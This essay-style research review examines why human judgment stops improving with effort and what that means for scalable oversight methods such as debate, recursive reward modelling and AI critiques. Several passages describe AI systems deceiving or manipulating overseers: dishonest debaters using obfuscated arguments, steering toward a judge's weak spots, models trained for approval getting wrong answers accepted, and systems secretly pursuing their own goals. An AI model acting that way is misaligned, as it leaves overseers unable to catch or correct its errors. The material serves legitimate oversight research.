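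For real forecasts, the model treats each forecaster's impression, *Z*₀, and the strength of all the factors that decide the event, *Z*\*, as continuous quantities:

bias = E[*Z*₀] − E[*Z*\*]

information = Cov(*Z*₀, *Z*\*)

noise = Var(*Z*₀) − Cov(*Z*₀, *Z*\*)

Here E is an average, Var is a variance and Cov is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. They estimated that training reduced individuals' error by about 7%. Of this, 6.2 percentage points came from less noise and 0.8 from less bias, while the forecasters' information did not improve.

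The course warned people about biases, but it worked almost entirely by making their judgments more consistent. So the problem a course is designed to fix is weak evidence of what was wrong with people's judgment. Teamwork reduced noise too, but it also reduced bias and improved information.

Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all the noise would have roughly halved the error. They acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects the model leaves out, although the model recovered the right values in simulated data. Slides from the business school INSEAD (2023) recommend that organisations look for noise directly with a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases independently.

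### What averaging can remove

Adding judges reduces noise, but only the part that differs between them. Suppose *n* judges each score an item with some error. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two judges' errors have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the total error is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, so ten judges reduce it by 90%. If ρ is 0.3, ten judges only reduce it to 0.37σ², and 100 judges to 0.307σ². It can't fall below ρσ², which here is 0.3σ², however many judges take part. Three independent judges would do nearly as well as thousands whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

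The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every item. If every judge scores every wine two points too high, the average will be two points too high.

Judges make correlated errors largely because they rely on related cues. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* presents a mathematical model of agreement between judges in which the correlation between cues is central. The paper directly compares adding a judge with adding a cue, and the model and its tests suggest that an extra judge usually adds more. This fits the experience of the handicappers.

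How people combine the judgments also matters. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew.

### A majority vote on lies

A majority vote can make a shared leaning worse. In the large review of lie detection, the average judge spotted 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Suppose that every judge has exactly these chances on every statement, that judges vote independently, and that half the statements are lies. With 101 judges, the chance that at least 51 vote correctly is:

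P = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101

Here *p* is one judge's chance of being right, and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 101. The table gives the results for several panel sizes.

| Judges | Lies spotted | Truths spotted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 61% | 54% |
| 11 | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| 101 | 27% | 99% | 63% |
| 1,001 | 3% | 100% | 51% |

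Replacing a single judge with a majority vote of 101 judges raises overall accuracy from 54% to 63%, but it also raises the share of lies that get through from 53% to 73%. With 1,001 judges, the majority believes almost everyone. Someone who needs to catch lies would do better with a single judge than with either panel.

The 101 judges' votes still contain useful information. About 47% of the judges vote "lie" when the statement is a lie, compared with 39% when it is true. If the panel calls a statement a lie whenever at least 44 judges do, it correctly identifies about 79% of lies and 80% of truths. Choosing that threshold requires a set of statements already known to be true or false.

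Real panels would probably do worse, because some liars are more convincing than others. Suppose each judge has a 27% chance of spotting each lie in the more convincing half and a 67% chance for each of the rest, which still averages 47%. Suppose also that each judge has a 41% chance of believing each truth in one half and an 81% chance for each in the other. A majority of 101 judges would then be right about 51% of the time, slightly less often than one judge alone, because the judges tend to make mistakes on the same statements even though they vote independently on each one.

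Counting the wrong verdicts on each item can show why a judgment has stopped improving. If 100 independent judges each had a 60% chance of being right on every item, between 50 and 70 of them would be right on almost any given item. An item that only ten judges get right is misleading people. An item that splits them evenly is more likely to have a weak signal, at least if the judges don't lean towards one answer.

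More thought can sometimes correct a shared error. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. About half the students at the most selective American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. A vote among students at those less selective universities would almost certainly produce the wrong answer, but each student could have found the mistake by adding the two prices.

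### Too little attention

People with little attention to spare may fall back on simple assumptions. Arkes and Kajdasz describe an experiment in which people watched a conversation between a doctor and a hairdresser while remembering a number. Those remembering eight digits relied more on stereotypes than those remembering two. They tended to remember the doctor as more intelligent, for example, even when nothing in the conversation suggested it.

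A second task like this can show whether attention matters, but not whether reviewers normally lack it. Shuffling the order of the items, as in the fatigue test for code review, can show whether reviewers tire during a normal session. If accuracy stays level during the session but improves with a longer time limit, reviewers need more time per item. If accuracy is low throughout, they could still be checking for the wrong things, as the code reviewers were until someone told them to look for security flaws.

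### The five tasks compared

| Task | Likely causes of the plateau | Effort tested | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling lies from truth | Weak signal, little feedback, a shared leaning towards belief | Experience, training, incentives, information | Training slightly, a single good cue, questions that expose contradictions |
| Spotting AI-made media | Signs that change with the generator, little feedback, shared errors | Time, training, incentives, more judges | The first 20 seconds of viewing, training on the same generator |
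| Reading medical images | Faint signs, noise, incomplete search | Time, experience, information, more judges | Experience, enough time, an independent second reader, AI support |
| Judging wine | Noise, differences in taste, no ground truth | Experience, training, more judges | Practice at telling wines apart, but nothing clearly for quality scores |
| Reviewing code | Attention on other problems, missing knowledge | Time, experience, instructions, AI reviews | An instruction to look for security flaws, and probably slower reading |

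Some of these diagnoses are better supported than others. Wine judges gave different scores to glasses from the same bottle, which is direct evidence of noise. The lens model supports the diagnosis of a weak signal in lie detection, but it relies on statistical assumptions. Untrained viewers did worse than guessing on some AI-made faces, and noise alone can't explain that, so they must have shared a mistaken idea of what a real face looks like. The role of feedback is less certain in all five tasks, because most training experiments combined it with instruction.

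Kahneman and Klein's conditions also help explain why experience seems to help radiologists find tumours more than it helps police officers detect lies. Tumours look much the same from one year to the next. A biopsy or later scan often shows whether the radiologist was right, whereas an officer who believes a liar may never find out.

An organisation can test for noise, shared errors and fatigue within the trial it already runs to measure effort. It only needs to repeat some items, shuffle the order and record each item's verdicts separately. A feedback experiment takes longer and needs a second set of items. Finding better material may mean changing how the organisation collects it.

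Repeating the tests after fixing one cause also makes sense, since it can hide another. A panel may remove most of the noise from reviewers' scores but leave a shared preference for long answers. Adding reviewers would then improve the scores little, but hiding each answer's length or telling reviewers to ignore it might help.

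## Which oversight methods assume that effort helps

If code reviewers do no better in an hour than in 20 minutes, that doesn't rule out every oversight method that uses their verdicts. Some plans count on people judging better when they take longer. Others only need people to judge small questions well, and could work with reviewers who never improve. Four assumptions are easy to confuse:

- More time gives a better verdict. This holds for radiologists up to a point, since they find more subtle cancers with unlimited time than in a quarter of a second.
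- A smaller question is easier to judge. People who rated only how detailed a statement was separated lies from truths better than people who judged its honesty.
- Judging is easier than producing. Checking a completed sudoku takes less skill than solving one. Lying is a counterexample, because almost anyone can tell a lie that a stranger will miss.
- Judges' errors are random or rare. Averaging removes random errors, and a well-designed procedure can survive a few others.

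Any of these can be true without the others. The narrower question about detail helped people detect lies, although training and experience had done little. But narrowing the task from a whole Hungarian contract to one clause won't help a reader who knows no Hungarian.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote a 2018 paper on amplification, openly assumes that more time helps. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he describes an AI system that takes a great many actions. People would understand any one of them if they investigated it for long enough, but they can't do that for all of them. Oversight methods are useful in this case because they reduce the effort needed to reach good verdicts. He thinks this case is more central than the one that discussions of scalable oversight often imagine, in which the system's actions are too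 subtle for anyone to understand.

Suppose a project can pay for 10,000 hours of expert review, and its AI system submits 100,000 code changes. That allows six minutes per change. If an expert needs two hours to find a well-hidden security hole, the project can properly check only one change in 20, even though its experts are able to check any single change.

Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to detect on any budget. But he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. Although a dangerous action by such a system could easily escape a six-minute review, he finds it implausible that the action would go unnoticed if the whole project's budget went into examining it.

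This argument still holds for many of the plateaus in the five tasks, because a whole project's budget can pay for specialists, tests and better information as well as more time. It fails only where no affordable kind of effort improves the verdict, but it becomes less useful if the one kind that works costs a hundred times as much as another look.

Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to collect far fewer verdicts and put far more resources into each. But where extra effort no longer improves judgment, this would give them fewer verdicts that are no better. He asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, especially when they check code for deliberately hidden weaknesses. He also points out that slow verdicts can cause delays, since an AI agent may have to wait for approval before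 it can act.

### What a person would say after thinking for longer

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) includes unlimited time to think in its definition of a correct answer. Under this definition, the correct answer is the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, had learned to avoid their own biases, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. An AI system would be aligned with that person's values if it gave that answer.

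The idea is most attractive for questions of value that no measurement can settle, such as whether a city should spend its money on trams or parks. An answer someone gives after learning the facts and noticing their own prejudices still seems better than their first reaction, and it is hard to say what else could make an answer better. The definition also removes ignorance and bias as well as haste, so evidence that time alone doesn't help is not an objection to it. But Irving and Askell warn that real moral judgments come from a messy combination of mental processes, and expect people to keep disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium.

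In an online discussion, Bridgers similarly argues that an AI system's action is by definition not in line with human values if no human would endorse it under the best conditions. Those conditions might include expert judgment, deliberation, and incentives to think reflectively. Bridgers concedes that "accuracy" may be a misleading word here, because people are the source of information about their own values.

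Irving and Askell also suggest finding good judges by comparing each person's verdicts with those of other judges, known experts, or people given more time to think. Verdicts reached with more time can stand in for correct answers if longer thought makes people more accurate. Otherwise, the comparison will favour people who quickly reach the same wrong answers as the slower group. Irving and Askell say researchers need a source of truth when they test this method, so a developer could try it first on questions with known answers.

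### Rating answers directly

Direct rating uses the human verdict as the training signal, and it mainly assumes that judging is easier than producing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person who couldn't control the robot's joints can still see whether it landed on its feet.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) explicitly assumes that for "many tasks", though not all, checking a result is easier than producing it. It supports this with a problem from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

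Leike and colleagues also admit an exception for yes-or-no questions. Anyone can answer "yes" when asked whether a program is safe, but checking that answer means working out whether the program is safe. They think checking becomes the easier task again if the system has to explain its answer, because evaluating an explanation is usually easier than writing one. That only helps reviewers who can tell a sound explanation from a persuasive bad one. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model for approval made people accept more wrong answers, which is a reason to test whether reviewers can tell the difference before relying on explanations.

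Direct rating tolerates random errors well. Irving and colleagues say that a model trained on human answers can't go beyond them, "except by removing unsystematic errors". If raters choose the worse of two answers 20% of the time at random, a model trained on enough ratings can still learn which answers are better. So a plateau is a serious problem for direct rating when it comes from an error raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, but only a modest one when it comes from noise.

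### Asking an AI system to find the flaws

A reviewer may find it easier to judge an answer alongside a list of its faults. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an OpenAI project that trained a model to write such critiques of computer code. People inserted bugs into an AI system's answers and recorded them, so the researchers knew what the critic should find. After training, the critic missed far fewer bugs. Leike estimated that getting the same gain from the model's initial training would have taken roughly 30 times as much computing power. But the test bugs were the same kind as the training bugs, and an experiment on whether the critiques made people more accurate was inconclusive.

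The method replaces a large question, whether 400 lines of code contain any bug, with a small one, whether line 40 contains a particular bug. People who are poor at finding bugs may still be good at recognising one, so it may not matter if more effort stops improving their search.

If reviewers' ability to recognise bugs has plateaued, a critic that only points to the faulty line may not help them. One reviewer in the experiment by Braz and colleagues noticed the obsolete method MD5 and thought it was a good choice, so pointing to the line would not have helped. Explaining the weakness might have helped if the reviewer had believed the explanation. But reviewers who believe every explanation will also accept false criticisms.

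People can also wrongly assume that work is sound because the critic found no faults in it. Radiologists found fewer cancers when an AI system had failed to mark them, and a reviewer given an empty list of faults may likewise miss the ones that are there.

### Splitting up the work

Amplification relies mainly on smaller questions being easier to answer. If more effort stops improving the way the question is split, a part is answered or the answers are combined, the result can be wrong, and the next model then learns to imitate it.

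Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues propose, splits the evaluation instead:

1. People rate the work of a simple AI agent, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. The agent trains on those predictions.
2. That agent helps people evaluate the work of a more capable agent, for example by summarising it or checking one aspect of it.
3. The more capable agent then helps people evaluate a third, and so on.

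To train a system that writes fantasy novels, someone would have to read every novel it produced. Assistants could instead give that person a plot summary, a grammar check and a report on how the characters develop. These tasks are simpler than writing a novel, and people can rate how well the assistants do them. But the person still has to decide whether the novel is good, and wine judging shows that people can be very inconsistent about quality even when they have the whole product in front of them.

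As the agents improve, people leave more of the details of evaluation to systems they have come to trust. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below. The list of things to evaluate has to be complete, because a new agent may push any neglected aspect in a harmful direction. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for what is missing.

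Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose a conclusion is right only if 20 independent judgments are all right. If each judgment has a 97% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰). If each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has an 82% chance. A reviewer whose accuracy has levelled off at 97% would look excellent in most trials, but may not be accurate enough for a long chain of judgments.

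One suggestion is that groups of agents could dampen small mistakes, but this would work much less well for errors that all the agents learned from the same raters.

### Debate and the ability of the judge

Debate also leaves the judge with a smaller question, but the debaters choose it. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The person only has to follow the one line of argument that two strong debaters thought mattered most, rather than compare every advantage of the two places.

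The same idea works very well in mathematics. Suppose an AI system called Alice gives a count of the prime numbers below a million. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the count, so Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob identifies which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to check some addition and whether that number is prime.

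Irving and colleagues describe the general case with formulas. *H* is the judge's verdict, *q* the question, *x* an answer and *y* an objection:

- Answering the question directly: *H*(*q*)
- Judging an answer: ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that there is an answer the judge accepts
- A debate with one reply: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that there is an answer the judge accepts whatever the opponent objects

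Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, a fast judge can in principle settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. It doesn't require the judge to improve with time, but we can't tell from it how often real people would be right about the last claim.

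*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that suits people better. One AI system writes a large code change and another criticises it. The dispute narrows from a function to a single step, then to a library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. Anyone can look up the version, so it does no harm if the judge's reading of the code stops improving with effort.

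*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the judge in a debate always has to settle a disagreement, and may be unable to when the truth and the lie are both too complicated to follow. *Confirmation bias* (2025) states that debate requires truthful arguments to have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

Irving and Askell have an intuition that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they would never have thought of, or correct a bias once someone points it out. A weak judge may accept any argument that confirms an existing belief, so the debaters learn to supply such arguments. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. But the range between weak and strong judges could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions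 that even strong judges would often fall short.

If Irving and colleagues are right, a judge whose performance levels off above the threshold is good enough, but one whose performance levels off below it needs a kind of effort that still improves the results. They list several to try, including practice, better instructions, selecting better judges and taking a majority vote. More time might reduce the tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions seem believable, but the evidence they cite is mixed. Two studies found that time pressure affected this tendency, and a third did not.

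An informal test by Irving and Askell suggests that the format of a debate can matter too. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed and so never corrected. In a second debate, on a different question, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert.

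Irving and colleagues' experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and revealed six of its pixels between them. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Debate raised its accuracy to 74.4% when it could choose any of the ten digits, and to 88.9% when it had to choose between only two.

Debate made the judge more accurate overall, but it also shifted the remaining errors towards the judge's weakest points. The errors were fairly scattered with random pixels, but in the debates between two digits the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. For example, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8.

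### When the smaller questions stay hard

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that splitting a question always leads to something people can judge. Irving, one of debate's inventors, is a co-author. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Someone eventually has to combine that research into an estimate of the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goal.

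Bowkis and colleagues say that current protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part of a question. They think some parts will still be hard enough that experts disagree. For example, an expert might have to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. That is a smaller question than whether the new system is safe, but the expert could think about it for a week and still have no way to find out whether they were right. A mistake could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

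Their second criticism applies even if people judge every part correctly. Suppose ten research papers each find evidence that the new system is safe, and each finding is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% and treats the papers as independent will double the odds of safety ten times and conclude that the chance of danger is about 0.1%. But if all ten papers rely on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one, which would leave the chance of danger at about 33%.

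More time on each paper wouldn't correct this, because the mistake lies in how the findings fit together. Some of the papers may be connected in ways that are hard to see, such as a shared method, AI authors with the same training, or human reviewers with the same bias. Three papers can depend on each other as a group when no two of them are correlated. Debate usually handles deductive arguments, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) warned that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Relying on a few key papers would reduce the problem, but it requires trusting whoever chose them.

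Bowkis and colleagues consider improving the judges directly, through selection, training, better software and structured discussion, but think this probably won't be enough because human judgment has basic limits. They don't reject splitting work into parts, which is still useful as long as people judge each part more accurately than they would have judged the whole, even if no part becomes easy. How often that holds in safety research is an open question, but researchers could measure it by having some people judge a whole finished project with a known result and others judge its separate parts.

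### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can also fail when the judge is perfect. Suppose a dishonest debater answers an easy question with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but has to challenge a particular step. A random choice has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false step. If it misses, the judge correctly approves the chosen step and the dishonest debater wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments appeared unplanned in earlier experiments.

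*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol that avoids the problem by not splitting the argument as the debate goes on. The debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. Irving, commenting on Shlegeris's post, called this the purest case of oversight as a matter of quantity. A person with enough time could check everything, and debate saves most of that time. But for a large code change, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works.

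Prover–estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

If neither side can locate the false step, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable. But some correct arguments lose too, because the prover has to find an argument whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability. An early version of the main theorem defined this condition wrongly, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

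*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this protocol and shows what the condition means in practice. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one if he checks one paper at random, and about a 96% chance if he checks ten. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

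A person still judges the last claim, such as whether one particular paper is sound. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers and no information about how they reach them. Further progress would require assumptions about human judgment, such as which kinds of questions people tend to get wrong.

### Allowing for a fraction of wrong answers

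Some newer methods drop the second debater and rely on conclusions that would stay the same even if a few human answers were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, have a single AI system report the answers a person would give to many small questions, then check a random sample of them with the person. If changing up to 1% of the answers can't change the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if more than 1% of the reported answers are false. In that case, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false answer about 95% of the time. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by returning the AI system to a saved state between questions, so that its answer to one can't depend on the others.

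These samples show whether the AI system has reported human judgment faithfully, not whether the human judgment is right. Chen and colleagues suggest protecting against human mistakes by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer from several people, but a majority vote won't remove an error that most of them share.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a form of debate that could tolerate shared errors if they are rare. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, though nobody knows which:

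Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ

Here *H*(*x*) is the human answer to question *x*, and μ (mu) describes how often each question comes up. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument holds up under every set of errors Bob could introduce this way. She can't rely on a single human answer, because Bob could mark that question.

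It is hard to know which questions to measure ε on. Suppose people are wrong on 100 of the 10,000 questions they normally meet, so ε is 1%. Trained debaters might end every debate on one of those 100, and the judge would then be wrong every time. The image classifier's errors on 8s and 9s are a small example of debaters finding a judge's weak points. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they don't know how many of the judge's answers are wrong.

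In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since people would use debate for questions without known answers and nobody could count the human errors. Dai also worried that only a tiny fraction of all questions may bear on any one claim. If ε is 1% of a million possible questions, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. Those might include every answer Alice needs, and she would then lose even when she is right.

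Irving gave two answers to the question of how to check ε. The first is to set ε by results, raising it until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. Irving admits this isn't a great solution, since it chooses ε based on whether useful work can continue rather than on what is safe. The second is that more resources, such as teams with more expertise and more time, sometimes give more accurate answers. Developers could compare those answers with ordinary ones, if they also knew which questions to sample.

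Estimating ε by comparing ordinary reviewers with a slower team again assumes that effort helps. Suppose ordinary reviewers are wrong on 20% of questions, and the slower team corrects 3 percentage points of those errors but repeats the other 17. A developer who treats the slower team as correct will estimate ε at 3%. The comparison only reveals errors that the extra effort corrects, so the slower team should use methods that work on that task, such as running the code or consulting a specialist.

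Roger Dearnaley added in the comments that the cause of an error matters. A tired or rushed person makes mostly random mistakes, while someone being manipulated by an AI system may make very predictable ones. Rest or extra time might reduce the random mistakes but leave the predictable ones.

Each of the five methods in the table needs verdicts to be accurate enough at particular points, not to keep improving with time. When developers do assume that time helps, it is mostly in defining a correct answer or deciding whether their judges are good enough.

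| Method | Where the human verdict enters | What it relies on | What fails if that verdict is stuck too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Every rating | Judging is easier than producing, and errors are random | The model learns the raters' shared errors |
| AI-written critiques | Accepting or rejecting each criticism, then judging the whole answer | A flaw is easier to recognise than to find | Reviewers believe false criticisms, dismiss real ones, or trust an empty list |
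| Amplification | Splitting the question, answering parts of it, combining the answers | Smaller questions are easier, and errors are rare | Wrong parts spoil the answer, and the next model imitates it |
| Recursive reward modelling | Choosing what to evaluate, and evaluating it with AI help | Judging is easier than producing at every stage, and errors don't accumulate | Agents exploit whatever people judge badly, and may pass the errors on |
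| Debate | The last disputed claim | Smaller questions are easier, lies are easier to refute than to defend, and errors are too rare to exploit | Debaters steer towards claims that people misjudge |

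## What happens when people judge AI answers with more time or help

All these methods depend at some point on people judging AI answers well. Researchers have tried to help people do this by letting them question the AI system, search the web, read a debate, or talk to other judges. People often do better with this help than alone, but it is much harder to make them more accurate than someone who believes every answer the AI system gives.

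### A person and a chatbot together

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. People had five minutes to answer the QuALITY questions, which was not enough time to read the whole story. The researchers, Samuel Bowman and colleagues, thought people had done well partly by cross-examining the model.

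*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, offers a less encouraging explanation for the factual questions. It suggests that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise believed the model. The researchers reanalysed the transcripts and found that people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, people were most accurate when they sent no messages.

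That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never evaluates an argument. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% correct. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, they get 76% right (40% plus 60% of the other 60%). The gain comes from facts the person knows and the model doesn't, so it will disappear once models know those facts too.

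The link between longer conversations and lower accuracy may not be causal. Someone who already knows the answer has little reason to chat, while a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a mistake. Review times that judges choose for themselves are misleading for the same reason. To measure the effect of longer conversations, researchers would have to randomly assign people different message limits. There was no such link for the story questions, perhaps because people who hadn't read the story could rarely answer without help.

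### Seven minutes with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants chose between two answers, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again, which took a median of about seven minutes. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers asked the model the questions directly, it got exactly three of each person's four right.

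The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by copying the answers the model gave the researchers.

They gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. If a wrong answer from the model is the signal, then:

d′ = *z*(0.375) − *z*(0.18) = −0.32 − (−0.92) ≈ 0.60

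*c* = −(−0.32 − 0.92) / 2 ≈ 0.62

That d′ of 0.60 is better than the roughly 0.2 people achieve when judging lies, but the participants leaned strongly towards believing the model. The score also overstates how well they evaluated its answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the correct answer during the chat after giving the wrong one earlier. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. They would find fewer contradictions in a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

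Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and were right more often when the model was wrong. But the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.38 compared with 0.33. The model was right three times in four, and doubting its correct answers made their probabilities less accurate.

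The experiment also tested incentives. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy. The bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 became more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning it, so this was a poor test of whether paying people for correct answers makes them more accurate.

### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

Seven minutes may have been too short, and the participants had no outside source to check the model against. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. They earned $17.50 per question. For each one, they went through the same steps:

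1. They said how likely each of the two answers was to be correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then gave new probabilities.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into when checking its answer. One of the 48 questions asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in the verb. GPT-4 suggested looking up both verbs.

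Final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. Copying GPT-4's answers would again have given 75%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the suggestions runs from roughly three percentage points worse to one point better, so they were of little use at best. The suggestions may have been the problem. Specialists thought that, for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

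Research made people more confident. Among those without suggestions, the typical probability given to the correct answer rose from about 53% at the start to 63% after reading GPT-4's answer, and then to 79% after the research. GPT-4 was usually right, so people who simply came to trust it more would also have become more confident in the correct answer.

They became more confident in its wrong answers too. The table shows how far the average change in each experiment would move someone who began at 50%. The GPT-4 figures are for people without suggestions and are estimated from the published averages.

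| | Confidence in the model's answer when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After chatting with GPT-3.5 | 82% | 69% |
| After reading GPT-4's answer and researching it | 88% | 78% |

The experiments used different questions and models, so the table can't show whether research made people more trusting than chatting did. But in the second experiment, people's confidence in wrong answers rose further between reading the answer and finishing their research to check it.

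In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues report that a common explanation from participants was that their research hadn't contradicted the AI. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

When someone researches an AI's answer and finds nothing wrong, how much that should reassure them depends on how likely the research was to expose an error. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise confidence from 75% to 79%. If the research would expose four in five wrong answers, finding nothing should raise it to 94%. A non-expert reading about evidence law has little idea how likely their research was to expose a wrong answer.

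More effort made people more confident in the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. People could also have become more confident because they overestimated how thoroughly they had searched.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its true average could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, this suggests that online research can be useful on these questions. The people in the main experiment had both the research and GPT-4's answer, but did no better than the group that only did research or than GPT-4 alone.

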